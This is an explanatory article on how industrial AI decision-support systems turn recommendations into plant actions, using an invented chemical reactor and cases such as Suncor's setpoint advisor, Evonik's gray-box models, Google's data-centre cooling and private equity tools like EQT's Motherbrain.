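# Industrial AI decision support: how a recommendation becomes a harmful action in production

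## What is an industrial AI decision-support system?

An industrial AI decision-support system is software that proposes an action in a factory, or in the company that owns it, and leaves a person to accept, change or reject the proposal. Actions range from running a furnace a few degrees cooler to overhauling a compressor a month early, putting fewer people on a night shift or buying a whole company. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, uses the US legal definition of AI, a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. Decision support covers the recommendations. A forecast that a pump will fail next month becomes decision support once the software also recommends replacing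 the pump now.

Some of these tools use machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data (in a plant, mostly sensor readings) and use them to estimate what will happen next. Others use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take a written request and produce a written answer, such as a maintenance schedule. A plant optimiser also searches through many combinations of settings and proposes the one that does best on its objective function, the quantity it is set to raise or lower, such as profit or energy use. The solution must stay within set limits, called constraints.

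### How a plant runs

Most of the automation in a plant consists of control loops, which make corrections directly rather than recommending them. In each loop, a sensor measures something, such as a temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, often a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to a 2023 guide to securing such systems from NIST, the US standards institute. A household thermostat works on the same principle. The loop cannot judge whether the setpoint is sensible, so even a good controller will hold a bad setpoint if somebody enters one.

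In a refinery or chemical works, a distributed control system links many control loops. A supervisory controller sends setpoints (target values) to the field controllers and collects their data, and one loop can also supply the setpoint of another. Software therefore already changes setpoints in plants without AI, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. A decision-support system instead proposes a new setpoint, perhaps with a rationale (the stated reasons, evidence and assumptions behind the recommendation), and someone has to judge whether it is a good idea.

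That person is often an operator. Operators watch the process on screens that show its current state and history, and change setpoints from the same screens. They work inside an operating envelope, the approved range of conditions within which the plant may run. Part of the envelope is set in software. NIST describes supervisory systems that engineers program with acceptable ranges and the response to start when a measurement falls outside them. The rest is in procedures and in what people know. Modifications to the plant normally have to go through a formal review, called management of change, before anyone makes them.

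Hazardous processes usually also have a separate safety system. In chemical plants, this is commonly a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, the system brings the process to a safe state, for example by cutting off the feed. Designers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Older designs had no connection between the two, although NIST notes that some vendors now sell them as one integrated product. Engineers call any independent safety barrier a protection layer. Other examples are an operator's response to an alarm and a relief valve that opens under pressure.

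The safety system measures temperatures and pressures. It receives no signal when an AI system makes a recommendation, and it does not react to a poor setpoint until the process drifts to a threshold. Engineers set these thresholds to guard against particular events they had identified beforehand, so a change that creates a hazard nobody thought of may not trigger one in time.

### Recommendation, decision and action

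Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in a widely used model of automation, divided the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each class to a different degree. Parasuraman et al. thought this choice was important because automation changes what people do and can give the operator new coordination work.

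It helps to distinguish between recommendations, decisions and actions, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. A recommendation is an option that the software has selected but nobody has yet committed to. A decision is a person's commitment to accept, change or reject it. An action carries out the decision, for example by entering a new setpoint in the control system, ordering a spare part or cancelling a shift. Different people may be responsible for each, and days may pass in between. For example, an engineer might read the rationale and approve a lower flow on Monday, but the operator who enters the number on Thursday night might never have read it, and by then the plant may be making a different product.

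How much of this a person does depends on the mode. In advisory mode, the AI displays a recommendation and a person carries it out. In closed-loop mode, the AI itself sends new setpoints to the control system, which is also how Imubit, a vendor of such software, defines the term. The software described in Johnson Controls' manual *Working with the Plant Optimizer* (2023) offers both modes. It runs central utility plants, which supply services such as heating and cooling to a site. A blue indicator means the software is in advisory mode, so it keeps calculating but has no control over the plant, and operators must adjust the setpoints themselves to get the benefit. A green indicator means it is sending setpoint commands and equipment requests. When a user asks to switch modes, the screen shows the change as pending until the plant's automation system accepts or rejects it.

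Advisory tools also exist for much larger sites. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* (2022) describes an engine that recommends setpoints across an oil-producing plant. For some products, advisory mode is a trial period. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes a platform whose controllers first give advice, which operators can compare with their own intuition, and later close the loop. Once the loop is closed, AI agents like those PTQ describes produce new setpoints every few minutes.

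Nobody can study a new proposal every few minutes through a twelve-hour shift. In closed-loop mode, people mostly make their decisions in advance, when they choose the objective, set the limits and switch the mode on. Software in that mode is no longer decision support under the strict definition. It still belongs to the same subject because the same calculation can produce the setpoint in both modes, and switching between them may take only a single request on a screen.

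Long before AI, control engineers used "closed loop" for any arrangement in which the output of a process feeds back to correct its input, and NIST uses the term in that sense. A plant full of closed loops in this older sense can still run its AI in advisory mode.

### Where the software sits

Engineers usually map a plant's equipment and computers with the Purdue model. Theodore J. Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s, according to PERA's *What is the Purdue Model*. Its five levels, numbered 0 to 4, run from the physical process at the bottom to business systems at the top. Control Global's *ISA95 “Levels” for Enterprise Integration* (2008) gives the time frames on which the upper levels operate. Many diagrams also show a Level 5 for corporate networks. Nasby (2019), in a workshop handout, says this level is an addition and that the true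 model stops at Level 4 because its developers did not anticipate applications outside the company. The right-hand column below comes from CISA.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Sensors, actuators and other instruments | Small pre-trained models in local controllers, for example to spot anomalies |
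| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens | Early detection of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
| 3 | Production management, maintenance and laboratory systems, and the historian (the store of past readings); works in seconds to shifts | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4, with 5 where people use it | Business systems for schedules, materials and stock; works in shifts to months | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of plant data together with office data |

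Not all sources divide the levels as the table does. CISA puts sensors and actuators at Level 0 and local controllers at Level 1, whereas PERA puts sensors and actuators at Level 1. In both schemes, machine-learning models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3, and language models are typically used in the business systems above, sometimes on data that the company has exported from the plant.

A system's level affects how its recommendations reach the equipment. NIST advises firewall rules that keep Level 4 devices from communicating directly with anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0. In a plant that follows this advice, a language model at head office has no direct connection to the valves, but its recommendations can still affect them through people's decisions. For example, a manager might read one and write a lower energy budget into the annual plan. The site then passes the target to a process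 engineer, and some weeks later an operator types in a new setpoint at Level 2, possibly without knowing that software suggested the change. A recommendation from Level 3 takes a shorter route because it can appear directly on a control room screen.

### How a private equity firm buys, changes and sells a company

A private equity firm buys companies with pooled funds, changes how they run and later sells them. In its typical deal, the leveraged buyout, it takes majority control of an existing or mature business using relatively little equity and a great deal of borrowed money (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2009, *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*). Before the purchase, it investigates the company, a process called due diligence. Afterwards, it follows a value-creation plan, a list of changes intended to raise the company's value. It can push those changes through because it sits on the company's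 board and selects and monitors its managers, according to *Private Equity Enforcement*, a speech from the SEC, the US securities regulator. A fund may have a horizon of ten years or more, according to the SEC's *Private Equity Funds*, but it tends to hold each company for less time. CEPR's *How Private Equity Firms are Designed to Earn Big While Risking Little* puts the planned resale within five years. CEPR, a think tank critical of the industry, argues that the model often leaves companies financially vulnerable. *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance* (2026), a research review, reports many studies in which productivity and growth improved significantly after buyouts. These findings are compatible, since a factory can become more productive and more indebted in the same year. An owner who plans to sell in a few years has good reason to favour savings that show up quickly.

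### An invented plant

A hypothetical chemical plant has one reactor. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by water running through a jacket around the vessel. A flow controller keeps the water flow at the setpoint operators enter. The electricity for pumping and chilling the water costs money every hour of the year.

A private equity firm has just bought the invented plant, and its value-creation plan includes a lower energy bill. The site has installed an AI system at Level 3, in advisory mode. The system analyzes the plant's records and proposes a lower setpoint for the cooling water to save energy. No equipment has failed and nobody has hacked the plant. The proposal may be sound, since a plant can easily pump more water than its reactor needs.

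Six steps lie between the owner's wish and the water in the jacket.

1. Objective: the firm wants to spend less on energy, and an engineer turns the wish into an objective function and a set of constraints.
2. Data: the AI system draws on the historian, with its past flows, temperatures, production rates and power use. Conditions that the plant never ran in, or never measured, are missing.
3. Recommendation: the system proposes the lower flow and may attach a rationale. That rationale is a faithful explanation only if it reports what actually produced the recommendation, and a persuasive paragraph can fail that test.
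4. Review: an operator, an engineer or a manager accepts the proposal, changes it or rejects it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, can do its damage here.
5. Implementation: somebody enters the new setpoint, and the flow controller closes the water valve part of the way. In closed-loop mode the software would send the setpoint itself.
6. Physical effect: less water passes through the jacket. How far the reactor warms depends on how much heat the reaction is giving off at the time.

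A person can stop an unsafe proposal at any step before the setpoint changes. After that, alarms, operators and the safety system have to prevent harm before the reactor heats up.

The physical effect also changes the data. At the invented plant, the historian will start recording temperatures at the lower flow. A system that learns continuously from sensor readings, like the one in *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing*, would then base its next recommendation partly on the results of its last one.

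## How does an AI system arrive at a process change?

Most plant optimisers make a recommendation in four steps. They take in past sensor readings, use a model to predict the plant's output from its settings and conditions, search for the settings with the best predicted result, and show those settings to somebody.

*Improving Energy Efficiency of Oil Platforms Through Optimal Loading of Diesel Generators* (Boodhoo, Triguero and colleagues, 2026) describes an oil platform off Scotland that burned most of its diesel in four generators. The researchers used 18 months of the platform's data to train models that predict how much diesel the generators would burn in a day at different power loads. They then used search algorithms to look for loads that would burn less. A model like this learns the link between load and fuel use from the records, so nobody has to write down the physics of a diesel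 engine.

### The calculation at the invented plant

Engineers usually write the search in this form:

maximise f(x, z) subject to g(x, z) ≤ 0

Here x stands for the settings that the software may change. At the invented plant, x is the setpoint for the cooling-water flow. z stands for the conditions that the software has to take as given, such as the production rate and the temperature of the incoming water. f is the objective function. The goal at the invented plant is to lower the energy cost, so f is the negative of the predicted cost. g stands for the constraints, and engineers write each one so that zero or less means "within the limit". If the reactor must not go above 80 °C, then g is the predicted reactor temperature minus 80.

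Suppose the model makes these predictions for an ordinary day (all the numbers are invented):

| Cooling-water flow (x) | Energy cost | Reactor temperature | g | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m³/h | $50 an hour | 74 °C | −6 | Yes |
| 90 m³/h | $43 an hour | 76 °C | −4 | Yes |
| 80 m³/h | $37 an hour | 79 °C | −1 | Yes |
| 70 m³/h | $32 an hour | 83 °C | +3 | No |

The optimiser proposes 80 m³/h, the cheapest flow that the constraint allows. With finer search steps, it would propose a slightly lower flow, at which the predicted temperature is exactly 80 °C. Less water is always cheaper here, so only the constraint keeps the optimiser from going lower. Optimisers often end up at a limit for this reason, so any safety margin has to be built into the limit itself.

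The answer also depends on z. At a higher production rate, the reaction gives off more heat, every temperature in the table rises, and 80 m³/h may no longer be allowed. The software therefore has to recalculate when conditions change.

The system then displays the proposed change. At the hypothetical plant, the screen might show the proposed flow next to the current 100 m³/h, with a predicted saving of $13 an hour. The predicted temperature, one degree below the limit, may not appear on the same screen.

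A person could do this search on paper, because there is only one setting. Real sites have many, and they affect each other.

### The Suncor system

Suncor Energy, a Canadian oil-sands company, has used such a system since January 2019. *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* describes the system, a setpoint advisor. *Regression Optimization for System-level Production Control* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives more technical detail. It identifies the company only as "a major Canadian oil-sands company", but the system is almost certainly the same one, because the start date matches and four IBM researchers worked on both papers.

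The site turns mined ore into synthetic crude oil. Two parallel processes extract bitumen, a heavy, tar-like oil, and dilute it. Another process turns the diluted bitumen into low-quality synthetic crude, and two parallel upgraders make better grades from that. Storage tanks sit between the stages. Each process feeds the next, so a setting that suits one can leave the next with too little or too much material.

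The IBM team trained a separate model for each of the five processes. Each model predicts how much its process will produce, given the setpoints (x) and the inflow from the previous process (z). The setpoints include the tonnage coming from the mine and the feed rates of the upgraders. The training data covered three years and came from more than 100,000 sensors and calculated values. Most readings arrived every five minutes, but laboratory results on quality and composition came every twelve hours. The team split the records by date to test each model on a period it had not been trained on. On the test data, the predictions were off by 4–8%.

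The optimiser then searches for the setpoints that produce the most synthetic crude across the whole site. Changing x at an upstream process changes z for the processes downstream, so the optimiser has to solve for all the processes together. Many of the constraints concern the tanks. For example, the tank in front of the upgraders gains what the previous process delivers and loses what the two upgraders draw, and its level has to stay between a minimum and a maximum. Each setpoint also has an upper and lower bound.

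The choice of model affects how well the software can search. For three of the processes, the team used decision trees, which put the inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests and then apply a simple formula. For the upgraders, they used a method that joins straight lines at bends. A standard solver can handle models made of straight pieces by using on/off variables to choose which piece applies, and it can prove that it has found the best solution. In a test with 200 different starting points, the solver found the best solution every time, in under 0.15 seconds on average. A conventional algorithm took about seven seconds and found it in 87% of runs with the straight-line models and 65% with the trees. The proof applies only to the model, and if the model is off by several percent, its best settings may not be the best for the plant.

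#### Why it stays near past operation

The IBM team had no simulator of the plant, and their software does not need a physical model of it. The software learns only from the plant's records, so its predictions have little data to support them in conditions where the plant has rarely run. A model trained only on flows between 60 and 100 will still return a number for a flow of 20, and that number will look as precise as any other. Phan and colleagues therefore keep the search near setpoints for which there is enough data. As a result, the search may miss an unusual combination of settings that would be better than anything the plant has tried.

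*Site-Wide Operations Management Optimization for Manufacturing and Processing Control* (2022), an IBM patent application, adds a limit on how fast a setpoint can move:

(1 − β) × previous setpoint ≤ new setpoint ≤ (1 + β) × previous setpoint

If β is 0.05, a setpoint of 100 can move to anything between 95 and 105 in the next period. This limit prevents sudden jumps, but without the other bounds it would not keep a plant near its past operation, because fourteen consecutive cuts of 5% would more than halve the setpoint. The patent application also covers software that suspends a physical process when actual output is too far from the prediction, which goes well beyond advice. Companies apply for patents on many things they never install, so the application is not evidence of what Suncor runs.

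#### How often it advises, and how people use it

The system gives its advice in near real time, though Phan and colleagues do not give a fixed interval. It could update very often, since new readings arrive every five minutes and the search takes a fraction of a second. But a plan can cover a much longer period. *Prediction Optimization For System Level Production Control* (Phan, Kalagnanam and colleagues, 2021), another IBM patent application, describes an advisor that manages setpoints over days.

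The software at the oil-sands site gives operators setpoints and also warns them of predicted process failures and of "lost opportunities", where production departs from the plan or from past performance. It also recommends how to run the site during breakdowns, when stock in the tanks can supply the upgraders for a while. Phan and colleagues do not report how often operators followed the advice, or what happened when they rejected it.

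An AI system's output may also reach people outside the control room. Daily Oil Bulletin's *Energizing The Oil And Gas Industry With AI*, which IBM sponsored, describes a similar project, possibly the same one, at an unnamed Canadian producer. The project covered 35 plants and used more than a hundred models. General managers could see the state of their plants on any device and, IBM claims, get a new production plan in a few minutes.

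#### How IBM estimated the benefit

Phan and colleagues compared the software's recommendations with a human expert's actions over one month, under similar constraints, maintenance schedules and raw material inflows. They report about 1.9% more synthetic crude with the software. That would be a lot of oil at a site this size, but the evidence is weak. One month is a short trial, the team gives no margin of error, and the gain is smaller than the models' prediction errors. Those errors can partly cancel out over a month, so the gain may still be real. It is also unclear whether the team measured the extra oil at the plant or calculated it with the model.

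*AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* gives the better-known figure, a business value of tens of millions of dollars a year. All ten of its authors worked for IBM, which supplied the system, so this is a vendor's estimate.

### Adding physics to the model

Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German chemical company Evonik that makes chemicals from molecules with four carbon atoms, builds its models differently. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the company announced in November 2026 that it had put them into live operation in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its engineers used more than a million simulations run in advance to build "gray-box" models, which combine AI with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. These models give a recommendation within seconds, while a full simulation can be too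 slow to help an operator whose feedstock has just changed.

Evonik says fluctuating raw material quality, which is part of z in the formula, is one of the problems its operators deal with every day. Simulations can cover raw materials and conditions that have never occurred at the plant, so a model trained on simulations depends less on how people ran the plant in the past and more on whether the simulation's equations are right.

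One of the models helps operators distil 1-butene out of a mixed feed. Operators got a dashboard based on the model in late 2024. Evonik's researchers reported in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026 that daily steam consumption was 6% lower on average afterwards. The product stayed within its specifications. This is better evidence than a press release because the researchers published their method and the company uses the system in its own plant. But it is still the company's own result, and something else may have changed at about the same time.

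### Learning by trial in a simulator

The optimisers above search for new settings each time conditions change. In reinforcement learning, most of the searching happens beforehand. A program called an agent tries actions in a simulated plant and receives a score after each one. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state of the plant. Once the agent is running the real plant, it reads the current state and applies the rule. Engineers train the agent in a simulator because it learns partly by making mistakes, which could be dangerous in a live reactor.

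Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several such agents now directly control the acid gas removal unit at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. The unit strips unwanted gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine, and it uses a lot of steam. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa built a detailed simulator and tested the agents on many kinds of disturbance. It then introduced them in one part of the unit after another, and finally integrated them with the plant's distributed control system. The existing safety functions and interlocks, which automatically block or stop unsafe operations, stayed in place.

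The Engineer Live article gives preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and roughly 5% in power. These are the vendor's claims, and the article doesn't explain how they were measured. It also says the algorithm works "without predefined models", which is true only in a narrow sense, since the agents trained in a simulator, which is a model of the plant.

It can be hard to make a simulator match the real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) examines a reinforcement-learning controller on a real factory energy system. The researchers calibrated their simulator with data from the real system, but several parameters reached the edge of the allowed range, which suggests that something in the simulator or the measurements was still wrong. The controller nevertheless ran stably in both the simulator and the factory, making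 a decision every 180 seconds. Its performance was difficult to compare with that of the old rule-based controller because the real trials started from different conditions.

Standard reinforcement learning also lacks the explicit process constraints of an optimiser, where g is written out and the solver rejects any setting that the model predicts would break it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning often struggles with complex systems that have hard constraints. Designers can lower the agent's score each time it breaks a limit, which teaches it to avoid doing so but does not make it impossible. The resulting policy is also hard to review because it gives only the next action, so an operator cannot see what the agent will do after that. The paper proposes letting the agent choose only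 the numbers in a step-by-step operating recipe, such as those that determine when to move to the next phase, so an engineer can at least read the recipe before the plant follows it.

### Assistants that write diagnoses and fixes

A language-model assistant takes alarm logs, maintenance reports or a question and writes a likely cause and a suggested fix, drawing on patterns in its training text and any documents it can look up. It can do this without calculating an objective f or checking a constraint g. Engineers can connect it to an optimiser and have it report the results, but readers may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a recommendation came from a calculation.

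Honeywell, which makes control systems, launched Experion Operations Assistant for control rooms in 2026. It uses language models together with other AI to analyse plant data and advise operators. In pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms 5–10 minutes ahead, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes one pilot in Port Arthur, Texas, at a refinery unit that turns heavy residue into lighter products. The system forecast five potential events there, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. These figures come from the companies running the pilot. Five is a small number, and it is hard to judge without knowing how many false warnings operators also received. TotalEnergies' manager at the site said only that the system "could contribute to safer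 operations".

Plant managers at GE Appliances can start the day with AI-generated reports on where there might be problems and how to solve them, according to NPR's *It can outthink me* (2026). NPR does not specify what kind of model writes the reports, so it may not be a language model. The data come from cameras and sensors in nine major plants. If a motor is running hot, for example, the AI flags it, and the plant can schedule a repair before the motor fails. The company also uses AI to optimise staffing. For now, when one part of a plant needs fewer workers, managers move the extra workers to other tasks.

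Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, estimates that a stopped assembly line costs $300–500 a minute, which is a strong reason to act on a warning quickly. He also estimates that each percentage point of improvement in plant performance, whether or not it comes from the AI, saves $1.5–2 million a year. Good has worked in manufacturing for nearly 40 years and says of the AI, "It can outthink me." He thinks it has narrowed the gap between veterans like him and people with five years on the job. Newer managers can now act on fixes they could not have worked out themselves, but they may also be less able to tell when a fix is wrong.

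Some of the same company's AI systems act without human approval. At its plant in LaFayette, Georgia, when a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music to call staff over. Stopping a line of ovens is usually safe even if the detection is wrong, but suddenly stopping a chemical process can create hazards of its own.

### From advisory to closed-loop mode

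Google's data centres are the best-known early case. In 2016, Google and DeepMind, an AI company it had bought in 2014, developed a system that recommended ways to cool the buildings with less energy, and managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. Google reported energy savings of around 40% in the cooling systems, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI would control the cooling directly "instead of human-implemented recommendations". ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* attributes the change to feedback from the people who managed the data centres day to day.

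The system worked as before, but its results now went to a control system instead of a manager's screen. According to Cooling Post, it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination that used the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. It then sent the actions to the data centre, where the local control system verified them before carrying them out, so the data centre could still refuse an action the AI had chosen. A person could also take over if an action seemed too risky.

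Many companies move in stages from reviewing an AI system's recommendations to letting it make changes automatically. Ambyint, a vendor of software for oil wells, worked with the producer Husky on a system that recommends changes to the speed of each well. According to the vendor's account in Daily Oil Bulletin's *Energy Excellence Awards*, an engineer typically reviews each recommended setpoint at the start of a pilot, but as staff come to trust the system, most let it make the changes automatically, and most of the wells then run autonomously. Trust alone is a weak reason to switch, because weeks of good advice in ordinary conditions don't test what the software will do in unusual ones. Evonik is at an earlier stage. Operators review the recommendations in its published method, but Chemical Processing reports that the company is developing automatic transfer to its control systems.

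Engineers can test a controller on past data before they give it control. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes one such test, called "advisor mode" although no operator receives advice. A program replays the log of a real production batch. At each step, it gives the controller the plant's actual state, records what the controller would have done, and moves to the next logged state. Engineers can then compare the controller's actions with those of the people who ran the batch. Because the plant never carried out the controller's actions, any improvement is only a prediction, in this case from models that the researchers built from the same data.

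After the switch, the operator mostly sets the objective f and the constraints g instead of judging each proposed x. PTQ (2025) describes this at a refinery, where operators received hands-on training to set constraints and targets and interpret the controller's adjustments. A mistyped limit is more serious in this arrangement because the software acts on it at every calculation until somebody notices.

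Operators also need to be able to take over, but they get less practice when software runs the process all day. Big West, a US refiner, also uses its AI controllers for training, according to Imubit's *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond*. Its team built common upsets, such as a change in feed rate or a disruption to cooling, into an offline version, and operators practised recovering from them. They competed for the best economic result and learned that many small adjustments at once worked better than single large ones. Imubit sells the controllers, so this is a vendor's account of a success. Competing for profit also trains a different skill from recognising when to switch the controller off.

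If the invented plant moved to closed-loop mode, its engineers would have to decide the lowest flow the software may set, the largest change it may make at once, and the conditions in which it must hand control back. Operators now judge these case by case. The engineers would also have to decide whether 80 °C is still the right limit when the software can hold the reactor at 79 °C all night.

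## How is AI used to choose acquisitions and plan changes at the acquired firm?

AI systems help private equity firms find and rank companies, read documents about them, and estimate what a new owner could change. People still approve the purchase and choose the changes. At the invented chemical plant, the buyers decided to cut the energy bill while they were still working out what to pay for the plant. Months later, the optimiser proposed 80 m³/h of cooling water, a figure that nobody who worked on the deal had heard of.

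### Finding and ranking companies

EQT, an investment firm based in Stockholm, has published several accounts of its own tool, Motherbrain. According to EQT's *Motherbrain*, the tool started in 2016 as a way for the firm's venture fund to find technology start-ups, because thousands appear every day and no person can rate them all. In *How Exactly is EQT Using AI?*, Alexandra Lutz, the head of the Motherbrain team, says it contains hundreds of millions of data points about companies, people and the connections between them, along with the firm's meeting notes, presentations and emails. Employees have added 140,000 of their contacts, and a program picks useful figures out of their notes so that they don't have to change how they work.

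The 30 people at EQT Ventures used to work in separate apps for messages, planning and email, which left the firm's own data scattered. According to VentureBeat's *How EQT Ventures' Motherbrain uses AI to find promising startups*, the fund rebuilt its systems so that all of this passed through Motherbrain, and it credits the change with much better predictive models.

Dealmakers at EQT Ventures use software that ranks companies. Alexander Fred-Ojala, the firm's head of AI, explains in Tech.eu's *How EQT uses AI to see the startup world differently* (2025) that the ranking takes account of a start-up's traction (roughly, how fast the business is growing) and its relevance to the fund. Dealmakers can see why a company ranks where it does, and they decide whom to call. Older methods relied on statistics such as website traffic. Language models can now read text as well, so the software can remind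 a dealmaker that a colleague once met the founder and suggest how to reopen the conversation. AI agents can also produce a longer assessment by analysing public data about a company and comparing it with EQT's internal data.

This method works well for finding software start-ups but probably less well for finding factories, because the list covers companies that leave digital traces. A maker of industrial solvents may have a dozen customers, little web traffic and a reactor from 1985. Fred-Ojala also says that his fund would be unlikely to invest in a 20-year-old company. Buyout funds mostly want established businesses, so they need other signals, such as profit margins or energy use per tonne. A buyer still can't learn from these whether anyone has inspected the relief valves.

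For mature companies, a search for similar businesses may be more useful. EQT uses similarity models to find competitors and add-ons, which are companies that an owner buys to combine with one it already has. *CompanyKG* (2023), a paper by EQT staff and others, treats this search as a problem on a graph, a network of companies linked by their relationships. A buyer that owns a chemical plant could use such a tool to look for similar ones. But a model trained on business data would rate two plants as nearly identical if they sell the same product to the same customers, even if their reactions give off very different amounts of heat.

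Many other funds have built their own platforms. *AI for Investment* (2023) mentions funds including Blackstone and KKR, and describes software that gives each recommended deal a score with its risks and upsides. Some platforms also track a company and recommend when to buy it. The paper credits these platforms with many successful deals. That claim is hard to evaluate because a fund can't see how it would have done with the companies it passed over. The company with the best score is also likely to be somewhat worse than its score, since errors in its favour helped put it at the top.

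### From the shortlist to the purchase

Once a buyer is interested, the seller usually opens a data room, an online folder of contracts, accounts, permits and inspection reports. A language model can summarise thousands of pages, flag contracts that a change of owner would cancel, and draft questions for the seller. Other software estimates how lower costs or weaker demand would affect profits. EQT's *Why private capital needs to embrace artificial intelligence* lists automated due diligence and modelling among the firm's tools. The deal team decides what else to ask for, which answers to believe and whether to send an engineer to the site.

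An article in EQT's magazine about "AI-native" private equity firms describes screening and early due diligence as well suited to automation, but not negotiation or the confirmatory checks before a deal closes. One person it quotes compares paying analysts $85,000 a year to gather information with using software that provides "85 percent of that". That is enough for a first look at hundreds of companies, but for a hazardous plant, the missing 15% could include a document critical to safety. At the invented plant, this might be an old laboratory test in which the reaction sped up sharply above 85 °C. If the seller left the test out of the data room, the software can't find it, and nothing in its summary will show that the test is missing.

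The deal then goes to the investment committee, a small group of senior people who vote on whether to buy. They typically get a memo with a price, a forecast and a list of risks, and software may have drafted parts of the memo. The committee can refuse to buy a dangerous plant, but it meets to judge an investment, so it is unlikely to discuss operating details such as the flow of cooling water.

EQT thinks machines are unlikely to fully automate investment decisions. Lutz expects people with algorithms to outperform people without them, and compares this to a form of chess in which amateurs with software beat grandmasters. But chess is much easier to learn from, because a game has a clear result within hours, while a buyout takes years and its result also depends on interest rates and the economy. Lutz gives no figures on how Motherbrain's picks have performed.

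### Zillow Offers

In 2018, the US property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes on a large scale directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. An algorithm estimated what each home was worth, and staff checked the home's condition before Zillow made a final offer.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to its quarterly results. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts and blamed a lack of capacity to renovate the homes it already had. About two weeks later, it announced it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said home prices had been far less predictable than the company had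 anticipated.

Some of this probably applies to buying companies. Sellers have information that the buyer's model lacks. A homeowner with a damp basement will accept an offer that assumes a dry one, while the owner of an unusually good house will turn down an average price, so the buyer ends up with too many of the homes it has overvalued. The owner of a factory likewise knows which overhauls are overdue. Zillow's case also shows that when one model helps to price thousands of purchases, an error in its estimate of the market affects all of them at once.

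Unlike Zillow, a private equity firm makes only a few purchases a year and may study each company for months, so people have more chances to catch a bad estimate. But it also learns more slowly. Zillow could see within months what its homes would sell for, and it stopped buying. A fund that has overestimated the possible savings at a factory may not find out for years, and in the meantime it may push harder for savings to make up the difference. An overpriced chemical plant might also be more dangerous than a fairly priced one, which isn't true of a house.

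### Turning the plan into work at the plant

Software can draft part of a value-creation plan by comparing the company with others. Suppose it calculates that the invented plant spends a third more on cooling per tonne than similar plants, and suggests cutting the cooling bill by 25%. The deal team judges the cut realistic and puts it in the plan. After the purchase, the board passes the target down to the engineer who sets up the optimiser.

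The size of the target then affects which settings look acceptable. By the optimiser's figures, cutting the flow from 100 to 90 m³/h would save 14% and keep the reactor comfortably below its limit at 76 °C. Cutting it to 80 m³/h would save 26% but leave the reactor only one degree below its limit. Only the second cut meets the target, so an operator who suggests 90 m³/h as a sensible compromise is proposing to miss the board-approved target.

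The target may be based on a poor comparison with other plants. Those plants might draw colder water from a river or run a reaction that needs less cooling. The deal team could have checked this, but the engineer has only the target and a date, and the list of plants may be in a file at the buyer's office.

Maintenance and staffing targets can arise in the same way. A program might show that similar sites employ four operators on the night shift while this one employs five. The manager still decides whether to cut the job, and has to know what the fifth operator does when an alarm goes off in one building while a delivery arrives at another.

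### Ventures that join ownership to AI

Some AI companies now work with private equity firms to carry out such plans. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, launched a services company called Ode with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes Ode as a $1.5 billion venture, a figure that TechCrunch reported first. Ode sends small teams of senior engineers into businesses to find uses for AI and build the systems. The teams use Claude when possible and rival models otherwise.

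Ode sells a service and its clients decide what to install, but the private equity firms that back it also own companies that could become clients. A plant manager might find it hard to refuse a supplier that the plant's owner partly owns. OpenAI has pursued a similar venture with private equity investors.

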